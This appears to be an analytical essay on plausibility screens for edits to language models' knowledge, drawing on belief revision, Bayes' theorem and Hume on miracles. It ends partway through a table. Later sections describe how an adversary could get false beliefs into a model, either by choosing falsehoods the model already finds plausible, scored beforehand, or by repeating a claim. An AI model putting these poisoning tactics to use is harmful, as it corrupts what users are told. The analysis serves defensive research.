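# What Plausibility Screens on Language Model Edits Cost: Rejected Surprising Truths, Entrenched Errors and Plausible Falsehoods

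## What a plausibility screen is and how it can go wrong

A plausibility screen is a rule that accepts or refuses a change to a language model's knowledge based on how likely the model already rates the new content. Developers need to make such changes because a model learns from a fixed body of text, which goes out of date, and because some of what it learned was wrong from the start. The screen is meant to keep falsehoods out of the model, but it also blocks true claims that look absurd.

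On 12 June 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly voted to cut the country's provincial-level units from 63 to 34, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Parliament passes historic resolution to cut provinces and centrally run cities* (2025). The new units, 28 provinces and six centrally run cities, began to operate on 1 July. If a model's training text ends in 2024, that text gives the number of units as 63 many times and never as 34. If the model's developer submits the new figure as an edit, the screen calculates the probability the model assigns to it, gets a very low number, and rejects the edit. The model continues to answer 63. The developer cannot tell from the rejection alone whether the submitted figure was false or was true but unfamiliar to the model.

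### Where a model keeps its facts, and where they run out

A language model contains numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It has no lookup table of facts, but researchers have found that its feed-forward layers, or MLPs, store much of its factual knowledge. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews the studies that probed and altered these layers and describes their evidence as strong.

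Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) show in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that "storing" is a loose word for this. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for a set of layers that was enough to produce the answer "German", but only if every layer in it was kept. To test whether a layer mattered, they replaced its activity with activity from a matching prompt about Bill Gates. For most facts the set held several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one other set could produce the same answer. This means a screen cannot read the number of provinces directly from the network, so it has to question the model and score the answers.

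A model's knowledge also has a cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Developers generally publish this date, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against relying on it because a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it. The knowledge can also stop earlier than the date suggests. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists three different dates: OpenAI declares July 2024, the model gives September 2021 when asked, and its answers to dated questions become unreliable after September 2023.

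The cutoff also need not be sharp. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 9,000 questions about financial facts by the month each fact became public, then fits each model's accuracy with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. Facts from the period of decline are hard for a screen to judge because the model may well have read about them, but probably in only a handful of documents, compared with years of documents that describe the earlier situation.

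### What an edit changes

An edit is a deliberate change to what a trained model represents as true, normally made by changing its weights. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises the standard set-up, in which a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*. The editor picks a prompt that expresses the fact and adjusts the weights until the output changes from the old object to the new one. The model's other answers should then change only where the new fact requires it. After the Vietnamese edit, a question about the area of the former Bình Dương province should lead to Ho Chi Minh City, while the answer for the number of provinces in Laos should stay the same. The reform requires many such changes. Vietnam also abolished 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and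 wards with 3,321, according to *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a test of models on the reform.

Some editing techniques directly alter a few components of the network. Synthetic document finetuning instead trains the model on many generated documents that all treat the new claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 such documents per claim in their main experiments, each about 500 tokens (word pieces) long. A screen could be applied before either technique.

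### Accepting everything, or only what is credible

Philosophers and logicians worked on this problem long before anyone edited a language model. Belief revision, a distinct field since the mid-1980s, is the study of how a set of beliefs should change when a new sentence comes in. In its classical form, the AGM model (named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson), a rule called Success requires the believer to accept the new sentence, whatever it says. The believer gives up older beliefs as far as consistency requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes Success as the most controversial of the basic rules, since a believer may sensibly find some statements too implausible to accept.

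Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, adapt an everyday example in which someone says, "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today." Most hearers would hold off on believing this, but they can accept it if they then learn that the King visited a local school today.

Credibility-limited revision drops Success. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, add a set C of credible sentences to the classical theory, and the definition takes two lines:

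> K ∘ p = K ∗ p, if p belongs to C
>
> K ∘ p = K, if it does not

Here K ∗ p is the result of classical revision. An input in the credible set C is fully accepted, and any other input changes nothing. The definition leaves open which claims C contains. Booth, Fermé and colleagues, in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, mention "insufficient plausibility" as one ground for rejecting an input, and a plausibility screen makes it the only ground. If P(p) is the probability that the model gives p before the edit, and t is a threshold, then C contains exactly the claims for which P(p) is at least t.

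Filling in C with a bare probability threshold can admit a general claim while excluding every specific version of it. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that Vietnam now has fewer than 63 provinces, and spreads that chance evenly over the 62 smaller numbers. Each number gets just under half a per cent. A screen with a 1% threshold would accept the news that the total has fallen but reject every specific lower total. This violates one of the plausible conditions on C that Hansson and colleagues list, which is that if "p or q" is credible, at least one of p and q should be credible on its own.

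The formal theory doesn't guarantee truth either. It focuses on consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the definition allows C to leave out true sentences. The same article distinguishes revision, where someone learns more about an unchanged world, from updating, where the world itself has changed. The Vietnamese edit is an update, because 63 was correct until 30 June 2025 and "63 in June, 34 in July" contains no contradiction. A screen that scores the claim without a date will treat a change in the world as a contradiction of the record.

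### Putting a number on plausibility

Prior plausibility is the probability a model gives a claim before the edit. Slocum and colleagues tried two ways of measuring it on 24 false claims that they meant to implant. They asked the unedited model to rate each claim from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). They also gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option, and recorded the log-probability of each option, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under the model. Less probable options have more negative values, so a probability of 50% gives about −0.7 and 1% gives about −4.6.

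They then checked which measure better predicted how well a claim took hold after synthetic document finetuning. The model's own rating was a fairly weak predictor. The log-probabilities did much better, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between claims. The sample was small, at twenty-four claims, and both measures were tested against how readily a claim takes hold, because nobody has an independent measure of plausibility.

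The gap between the two measures fits a worry that Hase and colleagues raise. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by writing that it is 80% sure and giving that statement a probability near 100%. It is unclear which of these reflects the model's belief. Two screens with the same threshold could therefore pass different edits if one used the answer's probability and the other used the model's stated confidence.

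### Screens by design and resistance by accident

Explicit accept-or-refuse rules exist for a related problem, choosing which notes an AI agent keeps outside its weights. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a gate that decides whether to store each fact an agent extracts from a conversation or document. It counts a fact as correct if it agrees with the source text, so a faithful copy of a false document would count as a success. The gate in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scores incoming items on their novelty and on their source's reputation and reliability. Novelty makes this gate more likely to accept an item, whereas it would tend to make a plausibility screen less likely to accept a claim.

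Models also resist edits when there is no screen. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) examines models trained on counterfactual edits such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish". Some of them gave the new answer when they replied at once, but when they reasoned step by step, they recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to what they had learned in pretraining. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) likewise notes that edited knowledge can revert to the earlier belief under interference.

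A plausibility screen and a model's resistance to an edit have to be measured differently. A screen decides once on each edit, before the weights change, so its designer can count the refusals and adjust the threshold. Resistance varies in degree and may appear only after the edit seems to have worked, and only for some kinds of question. The usual remedy is more or better training. Resistance also increases as prior plausibility falls, so it gives a fair idea of which edits a screen would refuse, but it does not provide a refusal rate.

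### Four outcomes

An edit is true or false, and the screen accepts or rejects it. The table's two false examples come from Slocum and colleagues.

| Content of the edit | Screen accepts | Screen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct update: the model now answers 34 | **False rejection:** the model keeps answering 63 |
| False | **False acceptance:** the model now holds that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Correct refusal: "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" stays out |

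The false rejection rate is the share of true edits that the screen refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of false edits that it lets in. *ConsistencyGate* reports "admission recall", which is one minus the false rejection rate, and "admission precision", the share of admitted facts that are correct, which also depends on how many of the proposed edits are false. Raising the threshold can't increase false acceptances or reduce false rejections.

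That trade is harder to accept when true claims are less plausible than false ones, as can happen with news. Slocum and colleagues picked newsworthy events from after the model's cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the event never happened. The real events tended to be surprising, so the false versions looked more plausible from the outset. When the false version is more plausible, any threshold low enough to admit the true one also admits the false one. Because the selection favoured striking events, these pairs don't show how often this happens with ordinary news.

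A surprising truth is a true claim to which the model gives low prior plausibility, and a plausible falsehood is a false claim to which it gives high prior plausibility. Changes in the world, like the Vietnamese reform, are the most obvious source of surprising truths, because the training text describes the world before the change. Scientific revisions are another source, because decades of textbooks may support the view that researchers have overturned. Facts about minority groups can also be surprising truths, even when they are neither new nor disputed. If the training text has little about a group, or describes it mostly from outside, the model may assume that what is true of the majority is true of the group.

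### Whether a model should refuse at all

Hase and colleagues argue against refusal by appealing to corrigibility, the property of an AI system whose behaviour people can modify even when the system has an incentive to stay as it is. They argue that if there were a universally trusted belief that people wanted a model to adopt, the model should adopt it however badly it conflicted with its existing beliefs. They draw on the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian, who describe beliefs as a web in which those at the core are harder to overturn than those at the edge, but any can be overturned. As a stress test, they would want editing tools to work even for the claim that the moon is made of cheese, although nobody can list what would follow from it. In a footnote, they allow that some edits, such as 2+2=5, conflict so strongly with everything else that one might reasonably not require any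 revision process to handle them.

However, they observe that edits come with almost no reason to believe them. A typical request in a dataset is a prompt and a target, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person told the same thing would want to know who said so. A model also ought to resist some requests, such as finetuning that strips out safety training or a user's attempt to talk a chatbot into something false.

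These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the first assumes a trusted source and the second assumes that no one knows the source. The main weakness of a plausibility screen is that, if it checks only the claim, it can't take the source into account. "Vietnam now has 34 provinces" has the same prior plausibility whether it comes from the text of the National Assembly's resolution or from an anonymous prankster, so the screen must treat the two alike. How much a good source should count is a question for probability theory. The footnote about 2+2=5 supports only a very narrow screen, one that rejects contradictions in arithmetic and would have let the Vietnamese edit through. The problems begin when the threshold is high enough to catch ordinary falsehoods about the world.

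These harms are hard to measure directly, because hardly anyone has screened weight edits for plausibility and counted the truths rejected. Theory can show when refusing improbable claims means losing true ones, and how an error can survive by making its own correction look unlikely. Experiments that train new facts into models, or present them with contrary evidence, measure how much the models resist new information. Deployed models' handling of real changes, and past reversals in science and medicine, give some idea of how often the truth is surprising. Comparisons between groups help show who loses most when edits are refused, and attack studies help show whether plausible falsehoods get through anyway.

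Hase and colleagues note that evaluations of model editing do not separate cases where a model should defer to an edit from cases where it should reject a false one. They also note that almost all of these evaluations measure how well a method turns a true output into a false one, so a model that resists the edit has kept a truth. Such tests don't measure whether the model would resist a correction to one of its errors just as firmly. That requires testing with errors the model actually makes, which Hase and colleagues point out get harder to collect as models come to know more.

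## Probability theory: when refusing improbable edits loses truths

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for changing a belief in response to evidence, gives the National Assembly's resolution more weight than a prankster's message. A screen that checks only plausibility can't make that distinction. Hase and colleagues take Bayesian reasoning as the gold standard for edits. They trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences built from Wikidata, an open database of facts, fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, and compared the two after each edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian ones, so editing doesn't do this calculation on its own. A screen could do it before the edit, but it would need a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the claim as well as the claim's prior probability.

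### The correct test

Let H be a claim and R the arrival of a report, here a proposed edit, that H is true. P(H) is the probability of H before the report, which for a screen is the model's prior plausibility. P(R | H) is the probability that the report would arrive if H were true, and P(R | not H) is the probability that it would arrive if H were false. A report can therefore turn up in two ways. With probability P(H) × P(R | H) the claim is true and the report arrives, and with probability P(not H) × P(R | not H) the claim is false and the report arrives anyway. Once the report is in, the odds on H are the ratio of the first to the second:

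> P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds on the claim after the report is received. The first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a model gives a claim a prior probability of 0.001, and a report supporting the claim has a likelihood ratio of 5,000. The report raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 5,000 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.83. A screen that refuses any edit with a prior below 0.01 still refuses this one.

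Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the same formula in logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior odds contribute −6.9 and the report contributes +8.5, for a total of +1.6. A total above zero means the claim is more likely true than false. A screen that uses log-probabilities compares only the −6.9 with a cutoff of −4.6 and leaves out the report's +8.5.

Leaving out the likelihood ratio does no harm if it is the same for every report. If that ratio is L, the posterior passes one half whenever the prior is above 1/(1 + L), so a single cutoff on the prior sorts the edits correctly. A cutoff of 0.01 is right for L = 99, so a developer who sets it is in effect assuming that every proposed edit, from any sender, is 99 times more likely to arrive if it is true than if it is false. The right cutoff would be about 0.0002 for the report with a ratio of 5,000,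 and one third for a rumour that is only twice as likely to circulate if true.

A probability of one half is the right threshold only if accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth are equally harmful. If accepting a falsehood is k times as harmful, the developer should require posterior odds of at least k to 1. The edit above has odds of 5 to 1, so the developer should accept it unless accepting a falsehood is more than five times as harmful as rejecting a truth.

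The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate in practice. Edit requests that contain only a prompt and a target, which Hase and colleagues criticise, give no basis for estimating either of the ratio's two probabilities. To apply the full test, a developer has to record where each edit came from and whether that source's earlier claims turned out to be true.

### Hume's case against improbable reports

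Hume made the classic case for letting improbability count against a report in his discussion of miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (first published in 1748). He argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something that hardly ever happens, that experience conflicts with our experience of how the world usually goes. The stronger body of experience prevails, but the weaker one reduces its force. A miracle violates a law of nature, so uniform experience counts against it. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

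Two of Hume's illustrations resemble a plausibility screen. One is a Roman saying about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato, who was famous for his honesty. The other is about an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first reports of its effects. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" and was right to require very strong testimony before changing his mind. But the reports were true, so Hume's own example is a false rejection.

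Scholars dispute how strict Hume meant to be. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), reads him as holding that uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of 1. A violation then has a probability of zero, which no testimony can raise, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, rejects this reading and quotes a 1761 letter in which Hume wrote that a weaker proof gives way to a stronger one. Hume also said that he would accept eight days of darkness over the whole earth in January 1600 if all authors and travellers agreed on it, but that he would not accept equally unanimous testimony that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and returned to rule for three more years.

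If Millican is right, a plausibility screen is stricter than Hume was. It treats every prior below the cutoff as zero, because even the best source cannot get the edit accepted. Earman's (1993) objection to zero priors in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* also applies here. Scientists spend years and large sums looking for events nobody has observed, such as proton decay, which would make little sense if the probability of finding one were zero.

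### What Price and Earman add

Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes's essay published posthumously, answered Hume in the 1760s. He imagined a newspaper that is right about two in three of the uncommon events it reports, such as a person living to a hundredth year or a woman giving birth to triplets. A reader who rejects nine such reports, because each event is rarer than a newspaper error, rejects six true ones. Price concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth", provided the witness has no motive to deceive.

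The newspaper example holds because its two-thirds is already a posterior probability, the share of the paper's surprising stories that turned out to be true. A developer who had a record of how often a source's surprising claims were true could use that figure directly and ignore the model's prior. It would be a mistake to use the source's accuracy on routine claims instead.

Earman shows how much that can matter with two cases that Price had also used. In both, the event has a prior probability of 0.001 and the witness is wrong one time in ten.

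In the first, a lottery has 1,000 tickets and the witness reports that number 79 won. If she is mistaken, she was equally likely to name any of 999 wrong numbers. The chance of her falsely naming 79 is therefore about one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is close to 9,000, and the posterior is 0.9. Adding tickets doesn't change the posterior, because the prior and the chance of that particular mistake shrink together.

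In the second, an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and the witness reports a white ball. Now every mistake about a black ball produces the same false report, "white". In 10,000 draws there would be about 10 white balls and 9,990 black ones. The witness correctly reports 9 of the white balls, but she also calls 999 of the black balls white. Only 9 of her 1,008 reports of white are true, or one in 112. Price missed this when he gave odds of nine to one in favour of a report that the single black ball had been drawn from a heap of 100. The probability that such a report is true is one in twelve.

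Hume was right that a low prior can be reason enough to disbelieve an honest witness, but as Price correctly argued, it isn't always. Whether it is depends on how a false report would have come about. Millican defends Hume's maxim for cases like the urn. He describes a test that is correct 99.9% of the time for a condition that affects one person in a million. A patient who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition, and most people guess far higher because they forget how rare it is.

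But Millican also finds that the maxim fails for ordinary news. In April 1967 Foinavon, a 100-to-1 horse, won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped the leaders. Even if the BBC got one report in twenty wrong, listeners were right to believe this one, because a mistaken broadcast would have been very unlikely to include that horse and that accident. Millican's revised maxim compares the event's prior probability with the probability that this exact report would appear if the event had not happened. For rare events, this is nearly the same as requiring the likelihood ratio to exceed the prior odds against the event.

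Most factual edits resemble the lottery more than the urn. The model from the previous section gave 34 provinces a prior of just under half a per cent, the same as each of the 61 other lower totals. Suppose a clerk who enters such figures makes an error once in a hundred times, and all wrong numbers are equally likely. The likelihood ratio for "34" is then about 6,100 and the posterior about 0.97. A specific claim from a careful clerk is enough to produce a ratio in the thousands. The vaguer claim that the number has fallen would have a much lower ratio, because many different mistakes would produce it. Yet only the vaguer claim passes a screen on the prior.

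Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the prior or the two likelihoods. Earman (1993) points out that people can obey every rule of probability and still disagree about these numbers, particularly where nobody has good records of how often such reports prove false. Scholars also disagree about whether this arithmetic is fair to Hume. Millican's *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"* (2024) calls both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument highly controversial. Vanderburgh's *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (2005) argues that Hume's idea of probability was never mathematical, but that defence doesn't apply to a screen that compares a number with a cutoff.

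### A batch of 1,000 edits

How much harm a screen does depends on the mix of edits it receives as well as on its cutoff. The following batch illustrates this with numbers that are all invented, including the refusal rates. The screen refuses 5% of routine truths, 80% of surprising truths, 96% of absurd falsehoods and 10% of plausible falsehoods.

| Kind of edit | Proposed | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
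| Routine truths | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Surprising truths | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Absurd falsehoods | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Plausible falsehoods | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 248 | 752 |

The screen lowers the share of accepted edits that are false from 10% to about 6% (47 of 752). But of the 248 edits it refuses, 195 (79%) are true and 53 are false, so it is worth using only if accepting a false edit does at least 3.7 times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

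This can seem odd, because the screen refuses 53% of the false edits and only 22% of the true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes the same structure in medical testing, where the meaning of a positive result depends on the test's error rates and on how common the disease is. Here falsehood corresponds to the disease, and only one edit in ten is false. A refusal raises the probability that an edit is false from 10% to 21%. A developer who concludes from the 248 refusals that the screen has caught 248 falsehoods is making the mistake that Millican describes in patients.

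The same refusal rates give very different results for other mixtures. These are invented too.

| Source of the edits | Routine truths | Surprising truths | Absurd falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods | True share of refusals | False share before screening | False share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch, as above | 700 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 79% | 10% | 6% |
| Curated news | 500 | 465 | 25 | 10 | 94% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
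| Crude vandals | 200 | 50 | 700 | 50 | 7% | 75% | 27% |
| Skilled deceivers | 200 | 50 | 50 | 700 | 30% | 75% | 76% |

The screen does best against crude vandals, where it blocks 677 falsehoods and loses 50 truths, a trade that most developers would accept. With curated news, it loses 397 truths to block 25 falsehoods. In the last row, it refuses 20% of the truths and only 16% of the falsehoods, so the accepted edits contain a slightly higher share of falsehoods than the original batch. A developer who refused the same number of edits at random would accept slightly fewer falsehoods.

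These losses occur only if refused edits are discarded. If they are sent to a person for checking, finding the 53 falsehoods in the mixed batch takes 248 checks, and the truths are delayed but not lost.

Treating each edit separately also ignores how edits depend on one another. The philosopher Robert Fogelin used the example of Henry, a man who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, to argue that low priors alone can make testimony unbelievable. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew instead attributes Henry's lack of credibility to the number of stories, each about an event that would have had to happen independently of the others. A batch of edits about the Vietnamese reform also contains thousands of improbable claims from one sender, about provinces and communes, but a single vote in the National Assembly accounts for nearly all of them. Anyone who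 accepts that the vote took place should find the rest much less surprising, but a screen that scores each edit against the unedited model does not take the vote into account.

### Who chooses the edits

The argument so far assumes that the model's prior roughly matches how often claims of a given kind are true. But a model whose probabilities are accurate on average can still be inaccurate on the edits people propose, because people propose corrections where they think the model is wrong.

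Suppose a model holds 10,000 beliefs, each with 99.5% confidence, and exactly 99.5% of them are right, so its confidence is well calibrated. Reviewers find all 50 errors and submit the right answers, but they also "correct" 10 beliefs that were already right. Of the 60 proposed edits, 50 are true, or 83%. The model gives each edit a probability of at most 0.5%, so a screen with a 1% cutoff refuses them all. The model's probabilities are accurate across the 10,000 beliefs but more than 150 times too low across the 60 edits, because reviewers are 995 times more likely to submit a correction for a wrong belief than for a right one. That likelihood ratio raises the odds that a proposed edit is true to 5 to 1.

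Real reviewers would miss many errors and object to more truths, so the ratio would usually be lower. The direction of the effect stays the same as long as they object to a larger share of errors than of truths.

Hase and colleagues cite an earlier finding that injecting falsehoods into models is easier than correcting their mistaken beliefs. This is consistent with the argument above, though other explanations are possible. They also suggest testing edits with facts from after a model's training data end, because the model should not already know them, but they question whether these are good substitutes for older, misunderstood facts. A model gives a low prior to a recent event because it has read nothing about it, and to the correction of an old error because it has read something wrong. How often a screen refuses edits about recent events may therefore be a poor guide to how often it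 refuses corrections.

An adversary biases the selection in the other direction. Price described an early version of this problem, in which a group of people bet that a particular lottery number would come up first. They would hesitate to believe a report of that number from someone who knew of the bet, but would immediately believe one from a stranger who didn't. The mathematician Laplace later worked through the case of a witness with an interest in one of the numbers. If every false report in the 1,000-ticket lottery named number 79, the witness's report of 79 would be no stronger evidence than in the urn example, and the posterior probability that it was true would drop from 0.9 to 1 in 112.

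Price's cheat has to name the number in the bet, however unlikely it is, but someone who wants to corrupt a language model can often choose among falsehoods. The best choice against a plausibility screen is one to which the model already gives a fairly high probability. Suppose the model gives a false claim a prior of 0.3, and the sender is so unreliable that the claim is ten times as likely to arrive if it is false as if it is true. The posterior is then about 0.04, but the screen accepts the claim because the prior is above its threshold of 0.01. An adversary with access to the model, or to a similar one, can even score several drafts beforehand and submit one that passes.

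Vandals whose absurd edits fail have a reason to write plausible ones. As they learn to do so, the batch moves from the third row of the table towards the fourth. A developer therefore can't assume that the mix of edits measured before installing a screen will stay the same afterwards. Only attack studies can measure how often plausible falsehoods get through in practice.

### Priors need a date

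A model's prior can also be wrong because it is out of date. Suppose a model's training text names the holder of an office, and each year there is a 20% chance that someone else takes over. Ignoring the possibility that the old holder returns, the chance that the same person is still in office after t years is 0.8 to the power t. This is 0.8 after one year, 0.64 after two, and less than one half after a little more than three. A model that still gives its old answer a probability of 0.99 after two years has not adjusted for the time that has passed.

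After two years there is a 0.36 chance that someone new holds the office. If ten successors are equally likely, each should have a prior of 0.036, which is above a 1% cutoff. The undated model gives all ten together only 0.01, or 0.001 each, so the screen rejects the correct edit whichever of them takes office.

Hume's Indian prince made much the same mistake about climate rather than time. In a later footnote, Hume added that the inhabitants of Sumatra had always seen water fluid in their own climate but had never seen it in Muscovy in winter, so they could not reasonably be positive about what would happen there. A model with training text up to 2024 is in a similar position regarding 2026. Earman replies that all reasoning from experience extends beyond the conditions in which the experience was gained, so banning such extensions would rule out nearly all of it. The better remedy is to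 hold the conclusion with less than full confidence, and with less still as conditions become less familiar. The factor of 0.8 a year lowers confidence in this way for claims about who holds an office.

The factor is hard to choose because each kind of fact needs its own rate. An office with fixed terms changes hands mostly at elections, a share price changes daily, and the atomic number of gold doesn't change at all. The starting date may also be uncertain. OpenAI's declared cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B is ten months later than the date after which LLMLagBench found the model's answers unreliable. At a turnover of 20% a year, those ten months lower the chance that an office-holder is still in place from 1 to 0.83.

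A dated prior also helps much less when there are many possible new values. With the same generous rate of change for the number of Vietnamese provinces, spreading the 0.36 evenly over the 62 lower numbers gives each about 0.006, so a 1% cutoff still refuses 34. The model now assigns some probability to the old figure being out of date, but the new one can be accepted only with evidence about who sent it.

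## Theory of repeated refusal: how an error protects itself

Evidence about senders can build up. Five newspapers that separately report 34 provinces are much stronger evidence than one. A screen that looks only at a claim's prior plausibility never combines their reports, because each refusal leaves the model unchanged.

### A refusal leaves no trace

Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.01, and the screen's threshold is 0.05. Independent reports of the claim then arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. A Bayesian who starts at odds of 1 to 99 reaches a probability of 0.048 after one report, 0.20 after two, 0.56 after three and 0.97 after five. The screened model stays at 0.01 however many reports arrive, because the screen rejects each one and so leaves the probability below the threshold for the next.

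Credibility-limited revision produces this result by definition. Booth and colleagues extended the theory to sequences of inputs. In their model, a believer ranks possible states of the world from most to least plausible and treats some of them as credible. In the simplest version, a refused input changes neither the ranking nor the set of credible states, so no later input can build on it.

They also define a version in which refusing a report can widen the credible set. The refusal adds any state in which the report is true and that differs from a credible state in only one basic fact. A model may therefore accept a reform reported in stages that it would refuse if reported all at once. Suppose the only credible state is one in which Vietnam has kept both its old provinces and its districts. The model refuses the first report that the provinces have merged but accepts the second. If every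 report instead says that the provinces have merged and the districts are gone, the model refuses them all, because that state differs from the credible one in two facts. If two reports of the mergers come first, followed by two reports of both changes, the model ends up accepting both.

### Letting a refused claim gain plausibility

In *Improvement Operators*, Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed a form of belief change in which a new claim need not be believed at once. It becomes more plausible each time it arrives, and is believed after enough repetitions. Booth, Fermé and colleagues combined this with a credible set in *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, so a refused claim moves up the plausibility ranking and can become credible later.

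Their example is Bob, who lives under a dictatorship and doubts that demonstrations bring freedom or democracy. He ranks possible states of the world on four levels, the first two of which are credible, and all the states in which demonstrations work are on the fourth. When protests succeed in one foreign country, those states rise to the third level, but Bob's beliefs stay the same. After a success in a second country, they reach the second level, so the claim that demonstrations work is now credible, though Bob still doesn't believe it. He comes to believe it after a third success.

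This repairs the loss of accumulated evidence. A screen on a language model could do something similar by keeping a running score for each refused claim outside the weights. In the example with a prior of 0.01, a score updated by Bayes' theorem would be 0.01 when the first report arrived, 0.048 at the second and 0.20 at the third. With a threshold of 0.05, the screen would accept the third report and with it the claim outright, although three reports support a probability of only 0.56.

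An attacker can also exploit the repair. One of the rules that define these operators guarantees that any claim that doesn't contradict itself, true or false, is believed if it arrives often enough. Booth and colleagues have reliable, independent sources in mind, but the operator receives only the claim, so it can't distinguish five newspapers from one person who writes five times. A second copy from the same person would probably have arrived whether or not the claim was true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. If the running score uses a ratio of 5 for every copy, a falsehood with a prior of one in a million passes the 0.05 threshold on the eighth submission.

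Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, worked out when repetition does lead to the truth. They studied improvement operators without a credible set. Each input adds a fixed penalty to every state of the world in which the input is false, and the believer holds whichever state has the lowest total. They proved that the probability of settling on the true state approaches 1 as inputs accumulate, provided the inputs are independent and reliable. Reliable means that each input is more likely to fit the true state than any given false one, by at least some fixed margin.

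In simulations with 64 possible states, the believer converged fairly quickly, needing fewer than 50 inputs on average when the margin was 20 percentage points and no more than about 200 when it was just over 10. Schwind and colleagues also explain that operators that always accept the latest input are unsuited to this task, because a single false input makes the beliefs false even after hundreds of correct ones.

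An attacker who repeats a claim breaks both conditions. Suppose honest inputs have a margin of 20 points, and the attacker adds inputs that always fit one chosen false state and never the true one. Each honest input puts the true state ahead by a fifth of a penalty on average, while each planted one sets it back by a whole penalty. The false state therefore wins in the long run if more than a sixth of all inputs are planted.

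The obvious defence is to count repeated claims from one sender only once. That requires knowing which accounts belong to the same sender, since one person can open many. It also doesn't settle how much weight each sender's claim should get.

### Judging a source by what it says

A developer can measure a sender's reliability by comparing its earlier claims with what turned out to be true. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, call this outcome-based estimation. This method needs claims with known outcomes, and a new sender has none. The developer can instead judge the sender by whether its claims fit what the developer already believes. For example, if a stranger says the earth is flat, most people conclude the stranger is unreliable.

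Suppose a model gives a source an 80% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one guesses, so it is right half the time. The source now reports a claim to which the model gives a probability of 0.01. A reliable source would make this report with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108, mostly by mistake. An unreliable one would make it with probability 0.5. The new level of trust is

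> (0.80 × 0.108) / (0.80 × 0.108 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.46

This calculation does not depend on whether the claim is true. A source that reports a surprising truth loses as much trust as one that invents a falsehood with the same prior. Trust in a source that repeats a claim to which the model assigns 99% probability rises from 0.80 to 0.88, even if the claim is out of date. An error in the model therefore lowers trust in the sources that could correct it and raises trust in those that share it. A wrong assumption about a minority group could persist in the same way.

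The loss of trust also weakens the source's other reports. At a trust of 0.80, a report from this source has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. When trust falls to 0.46, the ratio falls to 2.2, so the source's next report is weaker evidence, whatever its subject. A sender who submits thousands of edits about the Vietnamese reform could lose most of their credibility on the first few.

If the source checks the same claim again and reports it again, the result depends on how the model does its bookkeeping.

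| Reports of the claim | Trust, updated one report at a time | Claim, updated one report at a time | Trust, all reports weighed together | Claim, all reports weighed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
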